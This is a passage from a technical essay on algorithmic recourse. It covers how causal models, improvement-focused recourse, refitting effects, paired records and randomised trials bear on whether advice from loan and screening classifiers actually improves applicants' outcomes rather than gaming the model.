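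The experiment should report the miss rate, which is the share of adversarial changes that V accepts, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of genuine improvements that V rejects. It should report both separately for applicants near the approval threshold, where the formula for Δ predicts the most misses, and for first and repeated attempts. A comparison with an ordinary second classifier would show whether training on pairs helps enough to justify the extra work. The simulation should also include regions with few applicants, since plentiful data everywhere would make both classifiers look better than they are.

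Artificial data can't show how common adversarial changes are among real applicants. The diabetes survey could give a rough answer, because it covers 250,000 people and many of its answers are simple, such as whether someone smokes or exercises. For many suggested changes, there should be enough people whose answers resemble the changed ones and who weren't in either classifier's training data. If V accepts a change that brings the predicted risk to 25 per cent, but half of those people have diabetes, the model's prediction was wrong and the check missed the error.

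## Recommending only changes that cause the outcome

Even a perfect pairwise verifier would pass change C, the mailing address in a rich district, because the model's predictions are correct for the people who live there. To reject it, a lender has to know whether getting the address would cause an applicant's real outcome to change.

### A small graph of causes and effects

A structural causal model (SCM) has one equation for each variable. The equation computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph. König and colleagues use the example of a hospital that wants to admit only visitors without Covid:

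vaccinated (V) → free of Covid (Y) → free of symptoms (S)

Each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Half of the visitors are vaccinated, and the other two equations are

Y = V + U_Y (mod 2), where U_Y is 1 with probability 0.09

S = Y + U_S (mod 2), where U_S is 1 with probability 0.05

"Mod 2" means that 1 + 1 = 0, so Y equals V for 91 per cent of visitors and is the opposite for the rest, and S equals Y for 95 per cent.

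An action replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value. Taking cough drops is do(S = 1), which replaces the equation for S. Y comes before S in the graph, so it doesn't change. Getting vaccinated is do(V = 1), which leaves the equation for Y in place, so it can change Y and, through Y, S.

By these equations, an unvaccinated visitor has a 0.005 chance of being free of Covid with symptoms and a 0.65 chance without them. A perfectly accurate classifier with a threshold of 0.50 rejects the visitor with symptoms and admits the one without. If the visitor with symptoms takes cough drops, their score rises from 0.005 to 0.65 and the hospital lets them in, but their chance of being free of Covid is still 0.005. The model error is zero and the causal error is about 0.65.

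Symptoms are an effect of the outcome, whereas the address in change C shares a cause with repayment, since family money helps people both to repay and to live in the district. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, give the similar example of a car insurer whose model favours minivans. Driving style, which the insurer cannot observe, is linked to both the choice of car and the risk, but buying a minivan doesn't make anyone a more careful driver.

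### Gaming, improvement and incentives

Miller and colleagues combine an SCM with a model of how people respond to a classifier. Each person chooses the change a that maximises f(x + a) − c(a; x), the new score minus the cost of the change. If these responses raise the average outcome in the population, the classifier incentivises improvement. Otherwise, by their definition, it incentivises gaming, even if nobody responds.

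One might expect a classifier to encourage improvement only if it uses causes of the outcome, but Miller and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose practice makes programmers more skilled, skill raises their test scores, and an employer looks only at the test. Let the cost of raising practice by a and the test score by b be

½(1.25a² − 1.5ab + 1.25b²)

The negative middle term makes it easier to raise both together than to raise each separately. The best response is then a = 0.75 and b = 1.25, so people practice more, which raises their skill, although the employer rewards only the score. Without the middle term, people would raise only the score.

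Designing such incentives requires causal knowledge. Miller and colleagues prove this by showing that a procedure for finding classifiers that incentivise improvement, if it succeeds whenever one exists, could also find the direction of every arrow in a causal graph. Suppose a bank knows that savings and debt are directly linked but not which affects the other. It uses the procedure to look for a classifier that reduces people's debt when they can change only their savings. If savings affect debt, the procedure finds one. If debt affects savings, changing savings can't affect debt, so the procedure finds none. The bank can work out the direction of every arrow by running the procedure once for each link.

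Observational data generally can't determine these directions, so the procedure must get its causal knowledge from another source. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise its effect on average. This fails if, for example, Y = εX and ε averages zero, because X then changes only the spread of Y. The theorem also applies only to a procedure that works for every such problem, so a lender may still find one good rule without knowing the whole graph.

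In *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023) reply that an institution can learn the causal graph by changing its scoring rule and observing how people respond. With n variables, this takes either n rounds or up to n(n − 1)/2, depending on how hard it is for people to change them. For 20 variables, that is 20 rounds or up to 190. The method assumes that people already know the graph, that the institution knows which variables are linked, and that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones. A lender would also have to wait in each round to see who repays.

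Yan and colleagues also find that rewarding an effect of the outcome can encourage improvement without special assumptions about how difficult each change is. In their model, people take into account that more skill will raise their test score. Suppose each unit of practice adds one unit of skill, and each unit of skill adds two points to the score. People can add a units of practice and raise their score directly by b points, as long as a² + b² ≤ 1. If the employer rewards only the score, people increase practice by 0.89 units, compared with 1 unit if the employer rewards practice directly.

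### The individual version of ICR

König and colleagues leave the classifier alone and change the advice. They argue that features people can game, such as symptoms, are often highly predictive, so relying on them less would make the classifier less accurate. Their method, Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR), looks for the cheapest action that makes a good outcome likely enough:

minimise cost(a) subject to γ(a) ≥ the chosen target

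Here γ(a) is the probability of the good outcome after the action. An older method, causal recourse, also uses causal knowledge, but only to predict how a change in one feature affects the others. It requires a favourable decision, not a good outcome. In the hospital example, it recommends cough drops (cost 0.1) over vaccination (cost 0.5).

The individual version of ICR computes the probability after acting, P(Y^post = 1 | do(a), x^pre), in three steps:

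1. Infer this person's noise terms from their features.
2. Replace the equations of the variables that the action changes.
3. Run the new equations with the inferred noise.

The person's outcome before acting is unknown, so the program draws it at random using the predictor's probability. It then infers the noise for the drawn value. It repeats this many times and counts the good outcomes.

An unvaccinated person is free of Covid but has symptoms with probability 0.09 × 0.05 = 0.0045, and is infected and has symptoms with probability 0.91 × 0.95 = 0.8645. The unvaccinated visitor with symptoms is therefore free of Covid with probability 0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.8645) ≈ 0.005. Since V is 0 for this visitor, Y equals U_Y, so U_Y is 0 with probability 0.995. Setting V to 1 makes Y equal to 1 whenever U_Y is 0, so γ is 0.995 for vaccination. For cough drops, γ is 0.005, because they leave the visitor's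 chance of being free of Covid unchanged.

(The example treats vaccination as if it had happened before the visitor could catch Covid. A vaccine doesn't cure an existing infection.)

The individual version needs the exact equations, but different equations can fit the same data. For example, another model could assign each visitor a random number between 0 and 1, with unvaccinated visitors free of Covid if their number is below 0.09 and vaccinated visitors if theirs is below 0.91. This model predicts the same frequencies as the original, even in a randomised vaccine trial, but gives the same visitor a γ of 0.90 instead of 0.995.

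The two models disagree much more about a vaccinated visitor with symptoms, who has a 0.35 chance of being free of Covid. Under the original equations, this visitor would have been better off unvaccinated, with a 0.65 chance of being free of Covid, because U_Y = 1 describes people who catch Covid only if they are vaccinated. Under the alternative, the chance without the vaccine would have been 0.03. No data on V, Y and S could show which model is right.

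*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen et al., 2020) showed that nobody can guarantee a favourable decision without the true structural equations.

Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, object that such methods treat a person's circumstances as fixed. In their example, a student fails an exam and retakes it two weeks later after attending office hours. The student's ability is probably the same, but sleep and stress may differ. If the visitor's circumstances were completely different the next time, the inferred noise would be useless and γ for vaccination would be 0.91. Plečko and colleagues propose using data on the same people before and after they act to learn how much of their circumstances carries over. A lender would have such data only for people who reapplied.

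### The subpopulation version

If the equations are unknown, ICR can use the causal graph to estimate the effect for a group of people who share the features that the action cannot affect. König and colleagues adapted this approach from Karimi and colleagues. In the example, vaccination can affect both Covid and symptoms, so no features are left to match on and the group is everyone. This gives γ = P(Y = 1 | do(V = 1)) = 0.91. If the hospital also recorded postcodes, which vaccination cannot affect, the group would be people with the same postcode.

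Including the visitor's symptoms would give the wrong comparison group, because this visitor may have no symptoms after vaccination. Only 35 per cent of vaccinated people with symptoms are free of Covid.

To compute γ, the program fixes the changed features and the group's shared features, then samples the remaining variables in causal order, each from its distribution given its direct causes. It can learn these distributions from ordinary records if no hidden variable affects two of the recorded variables, a condition called causal sufficiency.

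In both versions, γ is the chance of a good outcome after acting, not the increase in that chance. If a lender wrongly rejects an applicant who has an 80 per cent chance of repaying, the applicant meets a 75 per cent target without changing anything.

### From improvement to acceptance

A visitor who gets vaccinated also wants the hospital to let them in. König and colleagues do not require recommended changes to lead to acceptance, because that would exclude real improvements that the classifier does not detect. Instead, they show that a high enough γ implies a high chance of acceptance.

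Let t be the decision threshold and η the probability of acceptance after acting. Suppose the average score after acting equals γ. Accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most t, so

γ ≤ η · 1 + (1 − η) · t

and therefore

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and a threshold of 0.50, at least 90 per cent are accepted. In the hospital example, the subpopulation value of 0.91 guarantees an acceptance rate of at least 82 per cent. The actual rate is 87 per cent, since the classifier accepts everyone without symptoms and 0.91 × 0.95 + 0.09 × 0.05 = 0.869.

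For the subpopulation version, the average score equals γ if the classifier is optimal, the action changes only causes of the outcome, causal sufficiency holds, and the new feature values occur in the population the training data came from. Under these conditions, changing a cause does not alter the relation between the features and the outcome, whereas taking cough drops does.

The individual version can use information that the classifier lacks, namely the person's values before the change. In König and colleagues' example, a chain X₁ → Y → X₂, each arrow adds 0 or 1 with equal probability, and X₂ cannot exceed 2. A person with X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 2 must have gained 1 at both steps, so raising X₁ to 1 makes Y equal to 2 for certain. An ordinary classifier uses only the new values, 1 and 2, which are also compatible with Y = 1. König and colleagues put its probability for Y = 2 at one half,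 although their equations imply two thirds. Either figure understates this person's chance of improving.

The proposed solution is a second predictor that estimates P(Y^post = 1 | x^post, x^pre, do(a)). Like the pairwise verifier, it uses both the old and the new features, but it also needs the SCM and the action. Its average score equals the individual γ, so the same acceptance bound applies.

ICR leaves out information that an applicant might want. If a hospital's model rejects someone partly because of a spurious association with their country of origin, ICR recommends vaccination and doesn't mention the association. König and colleagues suggest also providing ordinary counterfactuals to people who want to contest a decision.

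### Results in simulated populations

König and colleagues tested ICR on four simulated populations, with ten runs of 200 people each. Two were abstract, one modelled programmers' skill and their profiles on the code-sharing site GitHub, and one was based on a real Covid screening model. The table shows the percentage of people with a good outcome after acting, then the percentage the original classifier accepted. The target was 95 per cent acceptance for the individual version of causal recourse and 95 per cent good outcomes for ICR.

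| Population | Ordinary counterfactuals | Causal recourse | ICR, individual | ICR, subpopulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three causes | 41 / 100 | 49 / 100 | 95 / 100 | 94 / 100 |
| Two causes, one effect | 17 / 98 | 23 / 100 | 96 / 98 | 94 / 97 |
| Programming skill | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 98 / 98 | 97 / 97 |
| Covid screening | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 95 / 95 | 90 / 90 |

When the outcome was programming skill, ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding more commits (saved changes to code). The classifier accepted everyone who followed this advice, but none of them were qualified. ICR recommended a degree or more experience. Its advice was rated as taking about a hundred times as much effort as causal recourse, 11.2 against 0.11, based on weights the researchers chose. They set one step of education or experience at 5 and a commit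 at 0.0001.

In the population with three causes, gaming is impossible because every feature affects the outcome. König and colleagues attribute the results near 50 per cent to the decision threshold, because a search that stops at a score of 0.50 should produce good outcomes about half the time. The 41 per cent for ordinary counterfactuals is lower, possibly because the search tended to find inputs that the classifier scored too high. Other models with similar accuracy accepted only 60 per cent of these counterfactuals, compared with 99 per cent of ICR's recommendations. This is weak evidence for errors like change B, because these models were also fitted without the original's penalty on large weights.

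The subpopulation version fell short of its targets in the Covid population. When the target was 75, 85, 90 or 95 per cent, the share of people with good outcomes was 61, 73, 81 or 90 per cent, respectively. According to König and colleagues, this can happen because the group of similar people includes some whom the classifier had already accepted, so the group's average can be too optimistic for those it rejected.

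All of these results come from simulations in which ICR was given the causal model that generated the outcomes. They are good evidence that advice aimed at acceptance can fail almost completely, but they don't show how well ICR would work with a causal model that a lender had estimated from records and expert opinion.

### When the graph is wrong or incomplete

Suppose a lender's graph wrongly contains an arrow from address to repayment. The program then treats the repayment rate of people in the rich district as the effect of having an address there, so γ for change C is 0.74 instead of 0.30. With a target of 0.70, ICR would recommend change C even though the predicted improvement won't happen.

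An arrow missing from the causal graph can also lead to bad advice. In an example by Plečko and colleagues, a lender approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1. If the graph has no arrow from income to spending, an applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 seems to need a raise of 0.5. But if the applicant spends half of any extra income, this raise increases the gap by only 0.25, and they need a raise of 1. If they spend all of it, no raise is enough.

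Hidden common causes are harder to rule out because the records don't contain them. In *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects*, von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) calculate a range for the expected effect of an action instead of a single value. If the lower end is above the decision threshold, the action succeeds in expectation. A lender could calculate a similar range for repayment, but would still need the causal graph and knowledge of which variables might share a hidden cause.

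*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where several causal graphs fit the data equally well. In its mortgage example, the data fit both a graph in which savings reduce debt and one in which debt prevents saving. The easiest action under either graph fails under the other, but changing both savings and debt works under both.

They also simulated 1,000 people described by 20 variables that form a chain, with 20 possible graphs. When they required an action to succeed under every graph, their program found advice for 341 people, and it worked for 251 of them. When they required success under at least 80 per cent of the graphs, the program found advice for 436 people. All of these actions passed a new check against the fitted models, but only 184 worked in the simulated world. The weaker requirement allowed an action to fail under up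 to four graphs, and the true graph could be one of them.

Requiring success under every graph can leave most people without advice. In a simulated loan study where applicants couldn't raise their savings directly, the stricter method found advice for 20 per cent of them with four candidate graphs and for 2 per cent with eight. "Success" in these experiments means a favourable decision, so the results don't show whether applicants' real outcomes improve. The candidates also always included the true graph, and a real lender couldn't be sure that theirs did.

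Newer work often still assumes that the causal graph is known. Avasarala and colleagues, for example, assume that the lender knows both the graph and the strength of every arrow in it.

### Change B and the brittle model

A simpler method than ICR is to allow only changes to causes of the outcome and use the classifier to evaluate the result. König and colleagues proposed this in 2021 for cases where the equation for the outcome is unknown. The method rules out change C but not change B, which reduces the loan by a few marks, because loan size affects repayment.

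Their later paper states that when changes to causes guarantee a certain score, they also guarantee at least that chance of a good outcome in the subpopulation. This is true only if the classifier is optimal. After change B, the score is 0.85 and the chance of repaying is 0.30. The 2021 paper warns that even changes to causes can take people outside the training data, where the model has to extrapolate.

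The full version of ICR avoids this problem in principle because it computes γ from the causal model rather than from the classifier's score at the new input. With a correct causal model and a target of 0.75, it accepts change A, which halves the loan and raises the chance of repaying to 0.78. It rejects B and C, which leave the chance at 0.30.

The individual version does use the classifier's score at the original input, where errors are likely to be smaller. In the hospital example, the classifier that König and colleagues fitted gives the unvaccinated visitor with symptoms a 0.013 chance of being free of Covid instead of 0.005, which lowers γ for vaccination only from 0.995 to 0.987. They show how to compute this starting probability from the SCM instead.

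The recommendations depend on the causal model's equation for the outcome, which König and colleagues assumed they knew in their experiments. If it is unknown, they suggest learning each variable's distribution given its causes from data. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is ordinary classification, and if all the features on a loan application are causes of repayment, it is the same task the lender's classifier was trained for. A lender who used that classifier as the equation would get a γ of 0.85 for change B and recommend it. As with an oracle, training a separate classifier would help only to the extent that the two made different errors.

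A brittle classifier can also reject people who really improve. For γ = 0.95 and a threshold of 0.50, the guaranteed acceptance rate falls from 90 to 70 per cent if the classifier's average score after people make the recommended changes is 0.10 below γ.

A lender can make the causal model less brittle by restricting its equations. It could require the chance of repaying to change only gradually with the size of the loan, so that changing the loan by a few marks can't raise that chance from 0.30 to 0.85. This restriction makes sense because such a small change hardly affects the instalments, which a loan officer knows without looking at the records.

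## What happens after people act on the advice

The methods described so far evaluate a recommendation before anyone follows it. Once people follow it, the lender makes different mistakes, refits its model on different borrowers, and reassesses the same applicants in new circumstances. Any of these can make advice fail even if it looked sound beforehand.

### More errors even when people improve

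*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) compares how often a classifier is wrong before and after rejected people follow its advice. It starts with an optimal classifier, which approves people exactly when their true chance of repaying is at least 0.50. This classifier has no errors for a search to exploit. Its decisions still become less accurate when people follow the advice, because a search for the smallest change stops at the decision boundary, where the outcome is least certain.

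Fokkema and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the compliant case, people who change their features become as likely to repay as those who already had these features. In the defiant case, their chance of repaying does not change. Suppose 100 rejected applicants each have a 0.30 chance of repaying. Rejecting them all is a mistake for the 30 who would have repaid. If they all move to the decision boundary, where the chance of repaying is normally 0.50, and get their loans, 50 default in the compliant case and 70 in the defiant case. Fokkema and colleagues prove that in both cases the error rate rises whenever anyone follows the advice.

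Fokkema and colleagues call advice harmful if it raises the error rate, but this measure treats refusing a good borrower as equal to lending to a bad one. In the compliant case, 50 people receive and repay a loan, whereas without the advice nobody receives one. Some lenders and applicants would accept more defaults in exchange. The result also depends on people stopping at the decision boundary. If the advice brings their true probability of repaying to p, the lender is wrong about a share 1 − p of them, which is below the original 0.30 when p exceeds 0.70. Change A, which halves the loan, reaches 0.78 and would reduce the errors from 30 to 22. They point out that existing search methods ignore the true class probability, so these methods would find such a change only by luck.

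A lender can also anticipate the advice and choose a different classifier. In the defiant case, its best choice cancels the effect of the advice, for example by requiring an address in the rich district from people it would previously have approved without one. The error rate is then the same as if nobody had received advice, but people have spent effort changing their features. This planning brings the error rate below its original level only in the compliant case.

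### Whether advice survives a refit

When many people follow the same advice, the lender's next model may no longer accept applicants for following it. König and colleagues call a recourse method performatively valid if the refitted model still accepts every application that the original model accepted. They assume that both models are optimal for their data, and they require this to hold when the model is refitted on any mixture of old records and records of people who acted on the advice.

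The refitted model keeps the same score at an accepted application if knowing who followed advice doesn't help to predict the outcome. Change A passes, because people who halve their loans repay as often as people who asked for the smaller sum in the first place. Change C, the mailing address in a rich district, does not. Residents repay 74 per cent of the time and people who rent a P.O. box there 30 per cent. If s is the share of renters among applicants with such an address, the refitted score is

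0.74 − 0.44s

It falls below the threshold of 0.50 when renters make up more than 55 per cent. The lender then also rejects the residents, who had not changed their applications.

The theory doesn't cover change B, which trims the loan by a few marks, because that change depends on a model error. Refitting the model should still stop the change from flipping the decision, because the first borrowers to follow the advice provide the records that were missing. Only 30 per cent of them repay, where the model had predicted 85 per cent.

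### The danger of effect variables

An effect variable is a feature that the outcome influences, as an infection influences symptoms. König and colleagues prove that, without hidden common causes, advice can fail after a refit for only two reasons: it changes an effect variable, or an effect variable influenced who received which advice. A lender that avoids both has a guarantee that its advice won't fail after a refit. To avoid both, it must leave effect variables out of the decision model as well as the advice, which may make the model much less accurate. The guarantee doesn't cover change C if the records omit the family money that affects both address and repayment.

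König and colleagues use the example of a closed psychiatric ward to show how changing an effect variable can fail. The ward decides whether patients may spend a day outside using a general risk score and a quick examination of the patient's mood, both scaled here so that higher is better. The model adds the two scores and approves patients whose total is zero or more. A patient with a general score of −1 needs 1 on the examination, and patients who get this result without learning the answers have a 50 per cent chance of a safe day. Those who learn the right answers have a 16 per cent chance, because only their general score helps predict the outcome. If half of the patients with these two scores have learned the answers, the refitted model gives them all a 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.33 probability of a safe day, and the ward rejects them all.

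The other kind of failure is harder to see, because it can happen when people change only causes of the outcome. The example is a company that screens software engineers by whether they have a degree and whether they are active on GitHub:

- Half of the applicants have a degree. Everyone also has a level of autonomy, which the company can't observe and which is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
- Applicants without a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55. With a degree, 0.45 is enough.
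- Among people without a degree, exactly the qualified ones are active on GitHub. Everyone with a degree is active.

The company accepts everyone with a degree, since 55 per cent of them are qualified. It rejects only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom have an autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they follow its advice and get a degree, those with an autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified, which is 18 per cent of the group (0.10/0.55). The whole group's applications now look the same as those of the earlier graduates, who are qualified three times as often.

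If one in five graduates in the new data got the degree on the company's advice, the share of qualified graduates is

0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.476

König and colleagues print 0.4844, which leads to the same decision. The refitted model rejects every graduate, including those who never received advice. A share of 14 per cent would have been enough. Nobody changed their GitHub activity on purpose, but it caused the failure because the company had used it to select people with low autonomy for the advice.

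This example is a problem mainly for the subpopulation version of ICR, the method that recommends only real improvements. That version would estimate the chance of being qualified after a degree at 0.55, the average for everyone. The individual version would account for the missing GitHub activity and estimate the chance at 0.18, so with a target of 0.50 it would not recommend the degree.

König and colleagues give two conditions under which advice to change only causes of the outcome remains valid after the classifier is refit. One is that the unobserved influences on the outcome and its effects are drawn again after people act, as the weather might be in the psychiatric example. The other is that a person's features carry the same information about these influences before and after the change. This holds, for instance, if the influences are added to the effects of the recorded causes.

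### Acceptance rates before and after the refit

König and colleagues simulated five artificial populations and one based on real college admissions data, each with one cause and one effect of the outcome. They gave advice to 5,000 rejected people in each artificial population and 1,000 in the college one, and calculated what would happen if everyone followed it. They then refitted the model on data in which a third of the records came from people who had acted on the advice. The table shows the percentage-point change in the acceptance rate of people who followed the advice, from the original model to the refitted one, averaged over ten runs.

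| Population | Ordinary counterfactuals | Causal recourse, individual | ICR, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, added noise | −94 | −93 | 0 |
| Linear, multiplied noise | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, added noise | −88 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, multiplied noise | −1 | −16 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −81 | 0 |

König and colleagues conclude that ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse fail severely. But in the fourth population, ordinary counterfactuals lost only one percentage point. The chance of a good outcome given the new features also fell by 16 points on average in that population, but it presumably stayed above the threshold for nearly everyone.

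The large losses show what happens when advice targets effect variables, but not how often it does so in practice, because König and colleagues assigned a lower cost to changing the effect than to changing the cause. Ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse therefore recommended changing the effect. The college results are also less realistic than the use of real students' data suggests, because the researchers assumed a causal graph, fitted a linear model to it and used this model to compute what each student would have achieved after acting on the advice.

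Most lenders refit more than once, and people respond to each new model. Avasarala and colleagues looked for a stable model, which stays the same when people respond to it and the lender retrains on the result. Their simulations use a parameter κ that is higher when changes are easier for applicants to make. On artificial loan data, complete retraining in every round settled quickly for small κ but never settled for κ of 5, 10 or 15, so the advice kept changing. On data from 30,000 Taiwanese credit card clients, it settled within a few rounds for every κ tested. Adjusting the model only slightly each round made its changes shrink steadily on both data sets, though not always enough to meet the stopping rule. Their theory guarantees convergence only for κ below about 0.00000001, so it is little help in predicting these results. The stable models predicted better than a model that ignored people's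 responses, and the advantage grew with κ. But all the responses were simulated, and the researchers also replaced the Taiwanese clients' default records with probabilities from a logistic regression.

### The same person before and after

The individual version of ICR treats a person's unrecorded circumstances as fixed. Plečko and colleagues give a formula for the student who retakes an exam, and it shows how much depends on this:

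score = office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

Office hours count as 1 for a student who attended and 0 otherwise. Ability, stress and sleep each follow a standard normal distribution. One student skipped office hours and scored 0, where a score of 1 is a pass. The table shows the student's chance of passing the second exam after attending office hours, if ability stays the same.

| Stress and sleep before the second exam | Chance of passing |
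|---|---|
| Exactly as before | 100% |
| Vary afresh, with the same averages | 50% |
| Vary afresh, with average stress one unit higher and sleep one unit lower | 14% |

Changing circumstances can also make useless advice look effective. If a student scored −2 without office hours, bad luck probably contributed. When stress and sleep on the second attempt are unrelated to the first, such students average −1.33 even if they skip office hours again. A lender that compared rejected applicants only with their own earlier records could mistake this kind of improvement for an effect of its advice.

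Plečko and colleagues call the first two rows of the table cases of post-recourse stability. In these cases, circumstances may change, but they come from the same distribution as before. Ordinary records then show how a feature will be distributed after an action, because people for whom the causes of that feature have been changed resemble people whose causes already had the new values. The records don't show where a particular person will fall in that distribution.

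### What paired records add

Paired records hold the features of the same person before and after acting. To use them, Plečko and colleagues convert each value into a rank among people with the same direct causes. If savings depend on income, for example, someone who saves more than 70 per cent of people with the same income has a rank of 0.70. They then describe how ranks before and after go together with a copula, a function that links two distributions regardless of their units. They chose Frank's copula:

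C(u, v) = −(1/θ) ln[1 + (e^(−θu) − 1)(e^(−θv) − 1) / (e^(−θ) − 1)]

C(u, v) is the probability that a person's rank is at most u before acting and at most v afterwards. The parameter θ sets how strongly the two ranks are linked, which Plečko and colleagues express as Kendall's τ. At τ = 1 everyone keeps their rank, and at τ = 0 the new rank is independent of the old one.

They write that for values of τ between 0 and 1, the expected new rank equals the old one. This can't be right. At τ = 0 everyone's expected new rank is 0.50, and for values of τ between 0 and 1 it falls between the old rank and 0.50. With τ = 2/3, for example, someone at 0.10 has an expected new rank of about 0.16. Rejected applicants often have low ranks, so the model predicts some rise in their ranks even without a useful action.

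A lender without paired records can't estimate τ. It can only try several values and see whether its advice holds up under all of them. With paired records, it can choose the τ that fits best and then test whether Frank's copula is suitable at all:

1. Compare the observed pairs of ranks with those the fitted copula predicts, and add up the squared differences.
2. Simulate new ranks from the fitted copula, starting from the same old ranks, and repeat the whole estimation on the simulated data.
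3. Do this many times. If the observed discrepancy is larger than nearly all the simulated ones, reject the copula.

Keeping the old ranks fixed matters because only rejected people have a reason to act, so the pairs don't represent all applicants. If the test rejects the copula, the ranks may depend on each other in a different way, people's circumstances may have shifted, or the causal graph may be wrong. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

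An alternative for such cases predicts a feature's new value from its old value, its old causes and its new causes. It doesn't require the copula or stable circumstances, but it needs many more paired records. The old value helps because it carries information about circumstances that persist. In a linear model where old and new circumstances have a correlation of ρ, including this information reduces the unavoidable squared error from σ² to (1 − ρ²)σ², which is a 64 per cent reduction when ρ = 0.8.

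Plečko and colleagues tried the methods on records of 10,459 people who had applied for a home equity line of credit. The data contain only one record per person, so they could only show how the predictions spread out as τ falls. For the other methods, they generated artificial pairs from a model fitted to these data. Each of the 100 repetitions used 5,000 ordinary records and 500 pairs. In one version, Frank's copula was correct and the test gave evenly spread p-values, as it should. In the other, everyone's rank rose after acting, and the p-values were mostly close to zero. In that version, the copula-free method came closest to the true distribution, followed by a regression that ignored the old values and then by the copula.

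These results show that the test can detect a violation as large as the one the researchers built in. They don't show how people's circumstances carry over in reality, and the methods predicted the classifier's decision, not repayment. The methods also assume that whether someone acts depends only on recorded features. If more disciplined applicants are more likely both to follow advice and to repay, paired records will make the advice look better than it is.

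### Paying people in Kenya to change their behaviour

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reports an experiment in which people responded to a real model. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built a smartphone app that recorded how 1,557 people in Kenya used their phones, and paid them according to what the app recorded. The app imitated digital credit, in which lenders predict repayment from phone use. Borrowers already respond to such lenders. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, qualifying for a larger loan was one of the five most common reasons for saving money in digital accounts.

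The researchers first used ordinary phone behaviour to predict characteristics such as income and intelligence test results. They then offered randomly assigned payments for changing particular behaviours, such as making more calls in a week or receiving fewer text messages, to measure how hard each one was to change. Outgoing communication was easier to change than incoming, and text messages were easier to change than calls, which cost more. People also found it easier to change the average length of their calls than how much the length varied.

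Björkegren and colleagues built a scoring rule that accounts for how hard each behaviour is to manipulate and relies less on the easy ones. It fits the original data less closely than a standard rule, but is designed to be more accurate once people respond to it. To test it, they offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as, for instance, having a high income. They also varied how much participants knew about the rule. Telling people how the rule worked reduced the predictive performance of standard rules by 23 per cent on average, compared with about 8 per cent for the new rule.

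This is much stronger evidence about gaming than a simulation, because the people, the payments and the changes in behaviour were real. It doesn't show whether advice can help anyone, since making more calls doesn't raise a person's income and the researchers' model leaves out behaviour that affects the outcome. Nobody received a loan, either. A lender could use the same approach to find out how readily applicants would rent a P.O. box, and give the address less weight. The lender still wouldn't know whether a smaller loan or a paid-off credit card makes people more likely to repay.

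### A trial of one recommendation

A lender could test whether a single piece of advice, such as paying off a credit card before borrowing, affects repayment. It would take rejected applicants with similar scores and give the advice to a randomly chosen half. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in discipline, luck and anything else the application form leaves out. After a waiting period, the lender would offer both groups loans on the same terms and record who repays. The wait should be the same for both groups because circumstances change with time. The lender should tell applicants they are approved only after the wait, since people who already know they will get the loan have less reason to pay off a card.

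Before starting, it has to fix what counts as repayment and how long it will follow each loan. Suppose 30 per cent would repay without the advice and the lender wants to detect a rise to 40 per cent. The number of borrowers needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.40 are the two repayment rates. Using 1.960 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and 0.842 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 = 353.3, which rounds up to 354 people per group.

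| Repayment rate without and with advice | Per group, 80% chance of detection | Per group, 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 91 | 121 |
| 30% and 40% | 354 | 473 |
| 30% and 35% | 1,374 | 1,839 |

The last row also applies if the advice works as hoped but only half the borrowers follow it. The average rise in the advised group is then five percentage points instead of ten, and the trial needs almost four times as many borrowers. Leaving out those who ignored the advice would not solve this, because the rest would no longer be comparable with the other group. If some borrowers drop out of contact, the trial needs even more.

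With 354 people per group and repayment rates of 30 and 40 per cent, about 460 of the 708 borrowers would default. The lender could limit the damage by keeping loans small and writing off the debts of those who default, but borrowers who expected this would have less reason to repay. If the model is badly wrong, a small pilot can reveal this and spare most of these borrowers. Suppose the lender makes 20 loans to people who followed change B. If the score of 0.85 were correct, the chance that ten or fewer repay would be about 1 in 4,000. If the true repayment rate is 0.30, the chance is 98 per cent. The full trial is necessary only for advice that passes the pilot.

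### What selective approval hides

Lenders normally see repayment only for the loans they approve. If a lender rejects everyone who didn't follow its advice, it has no outcomes to compare with those of the people who did.

Suppose a lender advises 1,000 rejected applicants. Of these, 400 are careful with money and have a 60 per cent chance of repaying, while the other 600 have a 10 per cent chance, for an average of 30 per cent. The application form doesn't show which type an applicant is, and following the advice doesn't change anyone's chance of repaying. But 300 of the careful applicants follow it, compared with only 150 of the others. The lender approves these 450 people, and 195 of them, or 43 per cent, repay. It had estimated their chance at 30 per cent, so the advice seems to have raised repayment by 13 percentage points.

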